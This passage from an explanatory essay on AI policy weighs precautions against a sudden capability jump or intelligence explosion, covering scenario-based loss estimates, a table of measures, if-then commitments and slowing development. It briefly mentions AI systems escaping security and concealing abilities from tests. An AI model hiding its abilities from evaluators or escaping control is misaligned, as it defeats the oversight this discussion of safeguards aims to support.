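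If they had said 1 in 2,000, however, the story would have added only $0.25 billion. The method makes guesses explicit but does not make them accurate. Vivid detail can also make a story feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues think the storytellers and the underwriters should be independent of each other, which should help. They also think the process can calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected ones. Their model assumes that the average loss is finite. That assumption fails with the heaviest tails, and the estimate would then keep growing as people imagined bigger disasters.

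Planners worried about jumps may find the stories more useful than the numbers. Writing a story means specifying who notices the problem, what they can do and how long they have, which can reveal that nobody at a company has the authority to shut a system down.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts under Yoshua Bengio, describes an evidence dilemma. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but they may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. The possibility of a jump makes waiting riskier, because the best evidence might not arrive until the jump happens.

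A decision often doesn't require an exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if there is a jump. It's worth buying if the chance of a jump is above 2 percent, so two people who put the chance at 3 percent and 30 percent should both buy it. If it cost $10 billion, it would be worth buying only above 20 percent, and they would disagree.

Precautions that help with or without a jump are even easier to justify. If the hundred researchers could lower the risk by 0.1 points in both cases, the expected reduction would be 0.10 points, more than from either specialised project. The table gives a rough judgement of how well some common proposals would do.

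| Measure | If change is gradual | If there is a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors inside AI companies | Can follow trends and find hidden problems | May be the first outsiders to know |
| Strong security around AI systems | Makes theft and escape harder | The same, with less time to fix mistakes |
| A tested procedure for stopping an experiment | Useful after a warning | Useful if somebody acts in time |
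| Using AI to supervise slightly stronger AI | Could work if the steps stay small | Likely to fail |
| Writing new rules after each accident | Can improve over time | Probably too late |
| Safety research on unfamiliar kinds of AI | Little use unless current methods fail | Could be the most valuable |

*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* recommends technical safety research for a fast takeoff and stronger government and institutions for a slow one. This makes sense for institutions that learn by trial and error, but a fast takeoff also requires institutions, and they must be in place before it begins. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* reports a warning from Chan and colleagues that the opportunity to act could close once an intelligence explosion begins.

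Most of what Chan and colleagues propose would help whether or not an intelligence explosion happens. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they want auditors inside the leading companies, and regular reports on how much research AI does, how fast it is progressing and where it makes high-stakes research decisions. They also suggest limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and the power to stop dangerous experiments. Reporting would do little harm if no explosion came, but limiting the pace of progress could do a great deal, so a limit needs stronger evidence or a clear condition for when it applies.

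Holden Karnofsky has proposed conditions of this kind, called if-then commitments. A company promises in advance that if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, it will shut the model down or add protections. The company takes on most of the burden only if the danger appears. These commitments work only if somebody detects the ability before it does harm, and Carpenter and colleagues note that tests can miss abilities that a system conceals or that the testers didn't think of. If a jump is possible, the limits should be well below the dangerous level, because the next model might skip the levels in between.

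Christiano would go further and probably slow AI development now, until companies and governments have the security and oversight they need to stop later. Slowing down would help most if a jump or an intelligence explosion is close, but it would also help if progress is gradual. The main drawbacks are that AI's benefits would be delayed and that less careful developers could catch up, which is why he also calls for international coordination.

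He also leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical way to make AI safe in case today's methods fail completely. This work is unlikely to succeed, and most of it will be wasted if current methods prove good enough. But governments can revise rules after each accident, whereas this research is hard to do quickly, so it has to begin before anyone knows whether it will be needed.
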